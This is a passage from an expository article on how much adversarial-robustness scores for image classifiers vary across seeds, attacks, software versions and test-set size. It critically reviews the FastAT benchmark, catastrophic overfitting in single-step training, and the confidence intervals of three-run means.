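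Software versions can also change measured accuracy. When Croce and colleagues added ImageNet to their benchmark, they found that using different versions of the PyTorch and torchvision libraries changed the same model's clean accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 images they used. They suspected small differences in how the libraries resize images, and kept the versions fixed. They noticed no such problem on the CIFAR datasets.

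### Models that give random answers

Repeated evaluations vary more when the model itself is random. Croce and Hein evaluated several randomised defences on CIFAR-10 five times each, with the weights unchanged:

| Defence | Test images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 1,000 | 84.9 ± 0.6 | 26.3 ± 0.85 |
| ME-Net alone | 1,000 | 87.2 ± 0.3 | 18.2 ± 0.82 |
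| En5RN | 10,000 | 82.39 ± 0.14 | 45.56 ± 0.20 |
| JEM-10 | 10,000 | 90.99 ± 0.03 | 9.92 ± 0.03 |

Even clean accuracy varies here, whereas for an ordinary network it would be the same every time, apart from tiny numerical effects.

The 0.85 is partly due to the small number of test images, since Croce and Hein used only 1,000 for ME-Net because the defence is slow to evaluate. By the formula above, the deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the same behaviour on 10,000 images would give about 0.27, close to the figure for En5RN. ME-Net's answers are still far less certain than those of an ordinary network. A deviation of 0.85 points on 1,000 images corresponds to 289 coin tosses, or 29% of the images, compared with 0.13% for the AWP network.

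Wu, Pan and colleagues show how randomness affects results on the same models. One of their attacks, RayS, which uses only the model's predicted class, had scores on the seven robust models that did not vary between runs. When the researchers added random noise to each attacked image just before the model classified it, the spread between runs rose to as much as 0.28 points.

### Retraining with the same seed

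Two training runs with the same seed can still produce different networks. The seed fixes the random numbers, but a graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change from one run to the next. The order can affect the result because 32-bit floating-point sums are rounded. For example, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Differences in training are usually far smaller than this, but each weight update builds on the previous one, so the two networks can be noticeably different after thousands of updates.

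Pham, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *DEVIATE*, present a tool that repeats a training program and compares the results statistically. They tried it on adversarial training code that Mądry's group had published for CIFAR-10. They kept the seed fixed, turned off the deliberate sources of randomness and trained each network eight times on FGSM images:

| Network | Test | Mean accuracy | Highest minus lowest | Deviation |
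|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | Clean | 87.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet32 | FGSM | 93.6 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| ResNet32 | PGD | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| WideResNet32-10 | Clean | 91.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| WideResNet32-10 | FGSM | 96.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| WideResNet32-10 | PGD | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |

Both networks misclassify almost every image under PGD, so they have almost no robustness to vary. The range of 5.1 points therefore can't be variation in robustness, although Pham and colleagues present it that way. The FGSM means are also higher than the clean means, so FGSM was making these images easier to classify. True robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because it is measured under the worst allowed change and an attacker may always leave the image alone.

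This is how a network behaves after catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) followed one such collapse on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch while the network still resisted FGSM. The 5.1 points therefore measure how well eight collapsed networks recognise images altered by the attack they trained on.

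Pham and colleagues make the same mistake when they compare the two networks. They use a significance test to conclude that the wide network is more robust, but the test only shows that it scores higher under FGSM. Their warning about single runs is sound, however. The best ResNet32 scored 95.6% under FGSM and the worst wide network 95.8%, so someone who trained each network once could have found a gap as small as 0.2 points or as large as 6.4.

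The clean accuracies are better evidence of same-seed variation because they measure what they are supposed to. They differ by up to 2.0 points for ResNet32 and 1.1 for the wide network. Pham and colleagues also cite their earlier work on ordinary training, in which sixteen same-seed runs of a ResNet56 differed by up to 1.9 points. A fixed seed therefore does not guarantee a repeatable result. Measuring how much the hardware alone changes PGD or AutoAttack accuracy would require networks that had not collapsed.

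Authors who train with new seeds rarely need to measure the hardware's share of the variation separately, because each run also has its own rounding errors and the deviation over seeds already includes them. But repeats with one seed leave out variation from the initial weights and the order of the images.

### Retraining with new seeds

Researchers have directly measured the effect of retraining for several adversarial training methods, mostly on CIFAR-10 and mostly in the appendices of the papers that propose them. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) compares standard adversarial training with and without ADR, the addition it proposes. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) introduces DAJAT, which alters the training images more heavily than usual. The table also includes the five runs by Cho and colleagues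 on imbalanced CIFAR-100.

| Training | Dataset | Runs | Clean deviation | Robust deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 (PGD-100) |
| With ADR | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.13 (PGD-100) |
| DAJAT | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Cho and colleagues' method | Imbalanced CIFAR-100 | 5 | 0.27 | 0.16 (PGD-20) |

All four rows are for a ResNet-18. For standard adversarial training, the standard deviation of robust accuracy is about ten times the 0.018 that Croce and colleagues found by repeating AutoAttack. If both figures applied to the same model, the attack would account for only about 1% of the variance. Repeating only the attack would therefore miss nearly all the variation that matters for comparing methods.

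If single runs of a method have a standard deviation of 0.18 points, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of $0.18\times\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.26. Two runs of the same method will therefore often differ by 0.2 points, as will single runs of two equally good methods.

ADR's lead is far too large to explain in this way. Its mean accuracy under PGD-100 is 54.91%, 2.3 points above the 52.6% for standard adversarial training. The paper also presents ADR's lower deviation across runs as a sign of stability, but the evidence for that is much weaker. The squared deviations differ by a factor of two, and with five runs each, even a factor of six could easily be chance.

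The DAJAT figures come from runs without weight averaging, which combines weights from different points in training and tends to make results steadier. Leaving it out was sensible because doing so shows how much the underlying method varies. DAJAT's deviation is still the lowest in the table, but three runs are too few to measure it well.

Other experiments gave larger deviations. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) covers a different threat model, in which the attacker can change only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Three runs of each of four methods gave deviations from 0.2 to 0.7 points. (These are labelled variances in the table's caption but standard deviations in the text. If 0.7 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.84.) For the usual threat model, the reported deviations of AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 were 0.58 for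 $l^p$-FGSM and 0.45 for N-FGSM. Since deviations vary by a factor of almost ten across methods and set-ups, an author cannot safely reuse one from another paper.

A standard deviation is also a poor summary when some runs fail, because three successful runs can give a tiny deviation even though a fourth might fail. Two TRADES models that differed only in their seed were 9.85 points apart under AutoAttack, because gradient masking was much worse in one of them. Pan reports 27.15 ± 0.04 for a fast method on CIFAR-100, but without its safeguard the method collapses in half of its CIFAR-10 runs.

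Much better data may already exist. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained 6,466 network designs with three seeds each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Training and evaluating these roughly 58,000 networks, including with AutoAttack, took about 107,000 GPU hours. Three runs are too few to measure the spread between seeds for one design, but pooling thousands of designs would give a precise estimate of the typical spread if separate results are available for each seed. The estimate might not hold for a WideResNet, because the networks are small and were trained for only 50 epochs.

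### A far larger spread in certified robustness

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, found deviations more than a hundred times larger than those in the table above. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and ten more to recognise frost in photographs of Mars. They tested the networks with a verifier instead of an attack. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within the bound can alter the network's answer, and the certified score is the percentage of images for which it finds a proof.

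The MNIST networks had a mean accuracy of 99.468%, with a deviation of only 0.057 points. Their certified scores were very different from one another:

| Dataset | Bound | Mean certified score | Deviation | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.989 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.986 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.966 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.834 |
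| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.311 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.733 |

Each score is based on only 100 images, so one image changes it by a percentage point. Le and Cao followed Jordan's work on run-to-run variance and split the 100 images into halves, then correlated the networks' scores on the two halves to check whether a seed that does well on some images also does well on others. On MNIST the correlations are close to 1, so the differences in score come from the networks and not from the small sample. The frost results are less clear. With 100 images, chance alone could produce deviations of four to five points between equally robust networks, and the deviations were between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six bounds that Le and Cao tested.

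The contrast between 0.057 and 28.9 is partly due to the design of the experiment. Le and Cao stopped training each network when its accuracy on the test images reached 99.4%, which forces the accuracies close together. They used ordinary training, with no attacked images, so nothing similar kept the certified scores close. The networks may also have stopped training after different numbers of epochs, which could have made them differ further.

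The choice of bounds matters even more. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the mean certified score falls from 81.6% to 22.3%, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If all ten networks had the same falling curve, shifted slightly left or right, shifts with a deviation of 0.001, about 14% of the middle bound, would be enough to produce the deviation of 28.9 points. At the usual MNIST bound of 0.3, more than forty times the middle bound, all ten networks would probably score close to zero, and the deviation would almost vanish.

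This may also explain why differences between seeds seem less important in another MNIST experiment. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) covers networks with ordinary and robust training, five seeds of each, and measures how far an image must move before the network changes its answer. For a single image, this distance varied less between seeds than it did between images within one network. A 14% change in distance looks small, but if most images have distances close to the bound, it can move a large share of them across it.

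The accuracy of adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 falls more slowly as the attack bound increases. One network from Wu and colleagues' collection has a PGD accuracy of 69.24% at a bound of 3/255, 48.26% at 8/255 and 17.74% at 16/255, a loss of about four points for each additional 1/255. If seeds shifted its curve by 14% of the usual 8/255 bound, the deviation in accuracy at that bound would be about 4.5 points. The five runs of standard adversarial training had a deviation of 0.18 points, which suggests that their tolerance to attack was much more uniform than that of Le and Cao's networks.

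A certified score also differs from a score under attack because it is a lower bound on robustness. Le and Cao gave the verifier five minutes for each image, so a network for which proofs are hard to find gets a low score even if no harmful change exists. Some of the variation may therefore come from how easy the networks are to verify.

Le and Cao compare their deviations with the largest gains in eleven papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and come without confidence intervals. Those papers propose ways to improve certified robustness, so their models may vary much less than networks with ordinary training. For the frost networks, Le and Cao find that the largest of six deviations, 11.8, is significantly larger than a gain of 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but the result would not remain significant after correcting for having chosen the largest of the six. Their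 advice to report uncertainty is still sound, but for AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100, repeated runs of adversarial training are a much better guide to the likely spread than the 28.9 points from MNIST.

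## A controlled comparison of more than twenty training methods

Repeated runs show how much one method's scores vary under fixed conditions. When papers compare methods, the conditions usually differ too, which is why MART has three AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-100 that span 3.88 points. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already complained in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* that researchers tested fast training methods under inconsistent settings.

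In April 2026, Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark, for which they reimplemented 21 methods in one codebase and trained them all themselves. Two of the methods use a multi-step attack during training. The others are fast methods, nearly all of which use a single step. These conditions are the same for every method:

- **Network:** a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet.
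- **Data:** only the dataset's own training images, with random crops and mirror flips.
- **Training:** 100 epochs in batches of 128, with one learning-rate schedule.
- **Label smoothing:** the training target takes 40% of the probability away from the correct class and spreads it over the classes.
- **Weight averaging:** the program keeps a running average of the weights and moves it 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each update. On CIFAR, the average therefore reflects roughly the last five epochs.
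- **Checkpoint:** the one with the highest PGD-10 score on 1,000 held-out training images, or 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.
- **Runs:** three, with seeds 0, 1 and 2.

Pan and Yao test each model with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and the constraint-relaxation (CR) attack.

### The CR attack

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, designed constraint relaxation (CR) as an alternative to AutoAttack that needs less computation. CR temporarily lets the change to the image exceed the bound, so the search can get past points where an ordinary attack would get stuck.

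The attack targets one wrong class at a time and takes 150 steps, divided into five intervals of 30. The step size starts at 4/255, half the bound of 8/255, and halves at the start of each later interval. For the first ten steps of an interval, the change to the image may exceed the bound by up to the step size, so the limit is 12/255 in the first interval. The limit then returns to 8/255, except at one later step, when the attack shrinks the change to 4/255 before continuing. After every step, the attack checks whether a copy of the image with the change cut back to 8/255 fools the model, so every success stays within the original bound.

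CR found more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models from RobustBench, including 28 of the 30 for CIFAR-100. It needed on average about one sixteenth as many backward passes. In the FastAT Benchmark, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 differs by at most 0.1 points between the two attacks for 19 of the 21 methods.

### Scores on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

These are the methods in the tables below:

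| Method | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| PGD-AT | Trains with a multi-step attack |
| PGD-AT-WA | PGD-AT with weight averaging |
| FGSM-AT | Trains with plain FGSM |
| N-FGSM | Adds strong random noise before the single step |
| FGSM-PGI | Starts the attack from gradients saved earlier in training |
| FGSM-UAP | Starts the attack from a change that works on many images |
| FGSM-RS-CS | Starts at random and smooths the course of training |
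| LIET | Removes information about the correct label from the training attack |
| GAT | Uses a guided attack to smooth the loss around each image |
| ELLE | Encourages the loss to be linear around each image |
| NuAT | Penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images |

The CIFAR-100 scores, with standard deviations over the three runs, are:

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
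|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT-WA | 57.62 ± 0.34 | 31.90 ± 0.14 | 26.90 ± 0.17 |
| LIET | 50.47 ± 0.69 | 32.44 ± 0.51 | 26.64 ± 0.13 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61 ± 0.34 | 31.85 ± 0.23 | 26.29 ± 0.16 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79 ± 1.07 | 32.08 ± 0.29 | 26.20 ± 0.26 |
| FGSM-UAP | 57.84 ± 0.28 | 31.07 ± 0.31 | 25.84 ± 0.24 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22 ± 2.73 | 30.35 ± 0.25 | 24.86 ± 0.46 |
| GAT | 65.52 ± 0.34 | 26.67 ± 0.16 | 22.06 ± 0.08 |
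| PGD-AT | 59.11 ± 0.39 | 25.82 ± 0.09 | 21.44 ± 0.23 |
| ELLE | 47.48 ± 3.45 | 26.34 ± 2.53 | 21.21 ± 2.37 |
| FGSM-AT | 39.50 ± 0.77 | 21.18 ± 0.54 | 16.62 ± 0.54 |
| NuAT | 52.63 ± 14.39 | 21.63 ± 1.70 | 14.41 ± 3.29 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the same methods scored:

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 44.80 ± 0.08 | 26.52 ± 0.17 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |
| PGD-AT-WA | 48.07 ± 0.97 | 26.15 ± 0.22 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |
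| FGSM-PGI | 47.89 ± 0.99 | 26.29 ± 0.07 | 19.55 ± 0.11 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.39 ± 0.36 | 26.37 ± 0.29 | 18.90 ± 0.28 |
| ELLE | 43.70 ± 0.83 | 24.91 ± 0.12 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| N-FGSM | 47.50 ± 1.55 | 25.22 ± 0.18 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 43.63 ± 0.55 | 25.71 ± 0.19 | 18.74 ± 0.11 |
| PGD-AT | 51.37 ± 0.19 | 22.78 ± 0.18 | 17.04 ± 0.08 |
| FGSM-AT | 39.99 ± 7.05 | 20.92 ± 4.43 | 14.87 ± 3.77 |
| GAT | 57.33 ± 0.61 | 16.94 ± 0.19 | 11.33 ± 0.06 |
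| NuAT | 26.63 ± 3.10 | 15.08 ± 0.55 | 10.20 ± 0.44 |

Across all the methods, including those left out of the tables above, the median deviation between retrained models under AutoAttack is 0.26 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.17 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy varies much more, with a median deviation of 0.98 points on CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that checkpoints were chosen by PGD-10 accuracy alone. If robust accuracy is nearly level for many epochs while clean accuracy is still changing, the chosen checkpoint may come from an early epoch in one run and a late one in another.

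The ranking of the methods sometimes changes with the attack. On CIFAR-100, LIET leads PGD-AT-WA by 0.54 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.26 under AutoAttack. FGSM-RS-CS leads FGSM-PGI by 0.23 under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.09 under AutoAttack.

Methods with similar AutoAttack scores can differ in clean accuracy by more than six points. LIET's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100 is 0.35 points higher than FGSM-PGI's, but its clean accuracy is 6.14 points lower. FGSM-MEP-CS, another single-step method, has the same AutoAttack score as N-FGSM (24.86%), but its clean accuracy is 6.38 points higher.

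Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match multi-step training with much less computation. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET trained in 3.2 hours, compared with 7.9 for PGD-AT-WA, and its robust accuracy was 0.11 points (11 images) higher. The time saving is clear and the robustness is close enough to call a match, but a difference of 11 images is too small to show that LIET is better.

### Weight averaging and the multi-step baseline

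Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method. But they list PGD-AT and PGD-AT-WA separately, and the two differ by 5.46 AutoAttack points on CIFAR-100. PGD-AT was probably trained without averaging. It also used 0.08 to 0.09 GB less memory on each dataset, which is consistent with not storing an averaged copy of the weights.

If so, the gap measures how much averaging helps one method, and it is larger than most gaps between methods. PGD-AT ranks 15th of 21 on CIFAR-100 without averaging and first with it. N-FGSM is 3.42 points ahead of the plain version and 2.04 points behind the averaged one. An author who used averaging for a new single-step method but not for PGD-AT could therefore report a lead of several points that comes mostly from averaging.

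### Rankings that change with the dataset

NuAT has the highest AutoAttack score of all the fast methods on CIFAR-10, 50.10 ± 0.18, but the lowest of the 21 on CIFAR-100 and the lowest of the 20 that Pan and Yao list for Tiny-ImageNet. GAT drops from eighth on CIFAR-10 to 13th on CIFAR-100 and 18th on Tiny-ImageNet. ELLE rises from last on CIFAR-10 to seventh on Tiny-ImageNet.

Pan and Yao say that the rankings are broadly the same across the datasets. The rank correlation between the AutoAttack means is 0.63 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 0.86 without NuAT, and 0.84 for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A single method can still rank very differently on two datasets, so a ranking on CIFAR-10 is a risky substitute for one on CIFAR-100.

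Agreement between datasets can also strengthen the evidence for a small lead. LIET beats FGSM-PGI under AutoAttack on all three datasets, by 0.10, 0.35 and 0.33 points. Each dataset required new training and has its own test images, so these leads support one another more than leads under several attacks on the same models would.

### How catastrophic overfitting happens

Some of the large deviations in the tables come from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of resistance to multi-step attacks during single-step training.

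FGSM training perturbs each image with only one large step. The model can learn to classify that version correctly while still misclassifying other images within the bound. If the gradient at the starting point turns in a harmless direction, the training attack stops working, and the failure doesn't show up in the training loss.

Pan followed this in detail by retraining FGSM-AT on CIFAR-10 and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, these figures changed:

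| | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. After the collapse, the training attack moved images in a direction unrelated to the one that fools the model. The model was in effect training on harmless images, which explains why clean accuracy rose. A PGD attack with only three steps also failed, and accuracy under it rose to 86%.

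Researchers have proposed several explanations. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), which introduces LIET, takes up one of them, that the single-step change contains information about the correct label. The attack uses that label to compute the gradient, so the model can learn to recognise the pattern of the change instead of the object in the picture. This could also explain why Pham and colleagues' collapsed networks recognised FGSM images better than clean ones.

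*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* instead points to gradients that are concentrated in a few pixel values. Let $g$ be the gradient for an image with $d$ pixel values. The participation ratio estimates how many of the values matter:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\sum_i |g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}\right)^2$$

It equals $d$ if all the entries are the same size, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. Because FGSM moves every pixel value equally far, the cosine between its step and the gradient is

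$$\cos\theta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

If a tenth of the values matter, the cosine is 0.32 and the angle is about 72 degrees. Most of the step then changes pixels that hardly affect the loss, and it takes the image far from the original. When gradients are concentrated, $l^p$-FGSM moves such pixels less. In support of this account, the paper shows a network that collapsed when trained under the l-infinity norm and another that remained stable under the l2 norm.

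Pan asks why training does not undo the damage. At points around the collapse, he moved in small steps from the running average of the weights to the current weights. After the collapse, this removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Because the loss changes so little, minimizing it does little to move the weights back. These explanations may all be correct, since they concern different parts of the process.

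### What a collapse does to a mean

The averaged weights in Pan's experiment kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. He also found 11 collapses in the training curves that Pan and Yao released for CIFAR-10. In seven of them the averaged weights never collapsed, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs for which he could recover the timing.

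The benchmark's checkpoint rule also protects scores, because it can select an epoch from before the collapse. That checkpoint has had less training and is often weaker, so a collapse may lower a score without bringing it near zero. For example, FGSM-AT collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 in all three of the runs that Pan repeated on CIFAR-10, yet its benchmark score is 37.28 ± 0.30. A small deviation can therefore mean that a method fails in much the same way every time.

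If only some runs collapse and the checkpoint rule does not catch it, the mean can describe none of them. ELLE's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 is 32.46 ± 25.27. Suppose that two of the three runs had the same score, $a$, and the other collapsed to $c$. Then

$$\bar a = \frac{2a+c}{3}, \qquad s = \frac{a-c}{\sqrt 3}$$

and solving for the two scores gives

$$a = \bar a + \frac{s}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad c = \bar a - \frac{2s}{\sqrt 3}$$

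With ELLE's figures, $a$ is 47.0 and $c$ is 3.3. The two better runs may have differed, but as long as neither scored above 51%, which would have been the best in the table, the lowest run must have scored between 3.3% and 3.7%.

The same calculation for the other columns gives a consistent picture. For clean accuracy the signs are reversed, because a collapse raises it:

| Column | Reported | Two similar runs | Collapsed run |
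|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.78 ± 8.82 | 72.7 | 88.0 |
| PGD-10 | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 52.7 | 46.7 |
| PGD-20 | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52.3 | 42.0 |
| PGD-50 | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52.3 | 37.0 |
| CR | 39.77 ± 12.77 | 47.1 | 25.0 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47.0 | 3.3 |

The collapsed run appears to have had 46.7% accuracy under PGD-10, only six points lower than the others, which would explain why a rule based on PGD-10 kept such a bad checkpoint. In a paper that reported only clean accuracy and PGD-10, the run would have looked slightly unusual, with very good clean accuracy.

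CR also seems to have missed most of the drop in accuracy, since it left accuracy 21.7 points higher than AutoAttack did. For NuAT on CIFAR-100, mean accuracies under the two attacks differ by 3.25 points. CR relies on gradients throughout, so gradient masking can make it overestimate robustness. Its good results on RobustBench models are consistent with this, because RobustBench excludes many of the models whose gradients would cause this problem.

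ELLE ranks last on CIFAR-10 by its mean, but a score of 47.0% would have placed it 14th. Neither rank fully describes a method that did reasonably well in two runs and failed in the third. Readers have to work this out from the mean and deviation, while listing the three scores would show it immediately.

The entry for N-AAER, a method that adds a penalty for abnormal attacked images, is even odder. Pan and Yao leave it out of their Tiny-ImageNet table, but Pan's later paper lists an AutoAttack score of 8.74 ± 11.65 and attributes it to the benchmark. Two runs scoring about 0.5% and 17.0% would give these numbers. Three runs could do so only if one scored about 22% or more, which is higher than any method's mean on that dataset. The entry therefore probably comes from two runs, one of which collapsed, although the benchmark's protocol calls for three.

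### Pan's guarded method

In November 2026, Pan used the benchmark to present a new fast method. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{cross-entropy}(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + m\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_a$ are the logits for the clean and attacked versions of an image, and $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ collect them for a whole batch of $B$ images. Both penalties grow as the attack changes the model's output more. The nuclear norm, $\|\cdot\|_*$, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is computed over the whole batch, as in NuAT, while the last term is computed for each image separately. The weights $\gamma$ and $m$ control how much each penalty counts.

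Pan adds a guard against collapse. After every epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images. If this accuracy is more than eight points below its best value so far, the program replaces the current weights with their running average.

Under AutoAttack, the method compares with two others from the benchmark as follows:

| Dataset | Pan's method | PGD-AT-WA | LIET |
|---|---|---|---|
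| CIFAR-10 | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 49.99 ± 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 26.64 ± 0.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47 ± 0.11 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 19.88 ± 0.09 |

Pan's own scores come from four seeds on the CIFAR datasets and three on Tiny-ImageNet. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD-AT. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method leads multi-step training by 0.25 points and LIET by 0.51.

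Pan took the other methods' scores from the benchmark instead of retraining them. This is safer than copying scores from an unrelated paper, because he followed the benchmark's protocol. Differences in software or hardware could still have affected the scores, and retraining LIET alongside the new method would have shown whether they did.

#### Did the guard prevent the collapses?

Without the guard, the method collapsed on two of four CIFAR-10 seeds:

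| Seed | AutoAttack without the guard | AutoAttack with the guard | Resets by the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Survived | 50.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 7.57 | 50.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.48 | 50.61 | 4 |
| 3 | Survived | 50.60 | 0 |

The two runs that survived without the guard have a mean of 50.67%. The mean of all four is 29.1%, which again is not close to the result of any single run.

Pan credits the guard with removing the collapses, but on seed 1 the guard never reset the weights. Training with the guard is the same as training without it until the first reset, so something else must have made the two runs on that seed differ. The cause may be small numerical differences. It may also be the program's use of random numbers, since Pan reports that merely adding measurements during training changes which seeds collapse.

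A separate experiment provides much better evidence. Pan ran one seed with two thresholds, and the runs were identical up to epoch 18. With a threshold of eight points, the guard triggered in time and the final score was 50.61%. With ten points, it triggered an epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the final score was 7.94%. This shows that the guard can prevent a collapse, but the four seeds include only one such case. Four runs without a collapse also don't rule out a substantial risk of one in the next run.

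#### How the CIFAR-100 weights were chosen

On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the guard never acted in the runs behind the main results. The scores there come from the training loss and its two weights. These are some of the settings that Pan tried on CIFAR-100:

| $\gamma$ | $m$ | AutoAttack, four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 26.10 ± 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 26.57 ± 0.14 |
| 1.25 | 4.5 | 27.15 ± 0.04 |

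Pan tried at least 11 combinations and scored them with AutoAttack. His protocol runs AutoAttack on the full test set, and he mentions no other images for this search, so he apparently chose the weights by their test scores. The method is 0.54 points behind LIET in the top row and 0.51 ahead in the bottom row, so its lead on CIFAR-100 depends on the search. A single run with $\gamma$ at 1.5 scored 27.12%, which makes it less likely that the chosen setting's score was luck, but the paper includes no comparable search for the rival methods.

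The deviation of 0.04 also needs some caution, because another four runs would probably differ more. The four scores are 27.20, 27.13, 27.13 and 27.13. Three models trained with different seeds would rarely classify exactly the same number of images correctly, and the neighbouring settings in the table have deviations several times as large.

Pan offers two arguments that the gain is real and not an effect of gradient masking. Adding targeted FAB and Square Attack after the two APGD attacks lowered the scores by at most 0.02 points. Pan's models also mostly fail on the same images as other healthy models, while a collapsed model fails on different ones. Both results make masking unlikely, but they do not address the choice of weights, which could favour the new method without any masking.

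### Shared settings and separate tuning

The benchmark uses the same network, data, training length, checkpoint rule and attack for every method, so none of these can explain a gap between two methods. If LIET beats N-FGSM by 1.78 points on CIFAR-100 under these conditions, the method is much more likely to be the cause than if the scores came from two different papers.

Using the same settings for every method can still favor some methods over others. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because every method uses them, but this follows only if every method benefits equally. Averaging can protect a model from catastrophic overfitting, so it should help methods prone to it more than others. A learning rate or label-smoothing factor that suits one loss may also suit another poorly.

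NuAT's last place on CIFAR-100, at 14.41%, may reflect a penalty that is too strong for the dataset. Pan's loss includes a penalty of the same kind, and a weight of 4.0 for it works well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same weight brought the AutoAttack score down to 11.20%, which Pan describes as the same failure as NuAT's. Lowering the weight to 1.0 raised the score to about 26%. Only a similar search with NuAT itself could confirm this explanation. Until someone does one, NuAT's last place is weak evidence that the method is unsuitable for CIFAR-100.

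The benchmark also uses one network per dataset, so a small lead on a ResNet-18 might not carry over to a WideResNet. Its authors have a stake in the results, since both worked on LIET and on FGSM-UAP and its two variants. They presumably know how to get good results from these methods, but they had to reimplement the other groups' methods. Their code is public, so those groups can check the settings and submit better ones.

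## What three runs and 10,000 images can resolve

Most scores in the FastAT Benchmark are means of three runs on 10,000 test images. The small number of runs and the limited number of images are separate sources of error, and each makes small gaps between scores harder to establish.

### How far off a three-run mean can be

A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance in the data. If many groups repeated an experiment and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Here the true value is a method's average score over endless runs. For $n$ runs with mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, the interval is

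$$\bar a \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

The multiplier $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. It is close to 1.96 for hundreds of runs but larger for a few, because $s$ is only a rough estimate with so few runs. For three runs it is 4.30. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on language models, uses this value for its three-seed error bars. Dividing 4.30 by the square root of 3 shows that the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

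LIET's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-100, 26.64 ± 0.13, therefore has an interval of 26.64 ± 0.32, or 26.32 to 26.96. The margin of error is about 2.5 times the printed 0.13.

The standard deviation is even less certain than the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution with true deviation $\sigma$, then $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For three runs, this quantity lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of experiments, which puts $\sigma$ between 0.52 and 6.3 times the printed figure. The last column below applies this to a printed deviation of 0.15:

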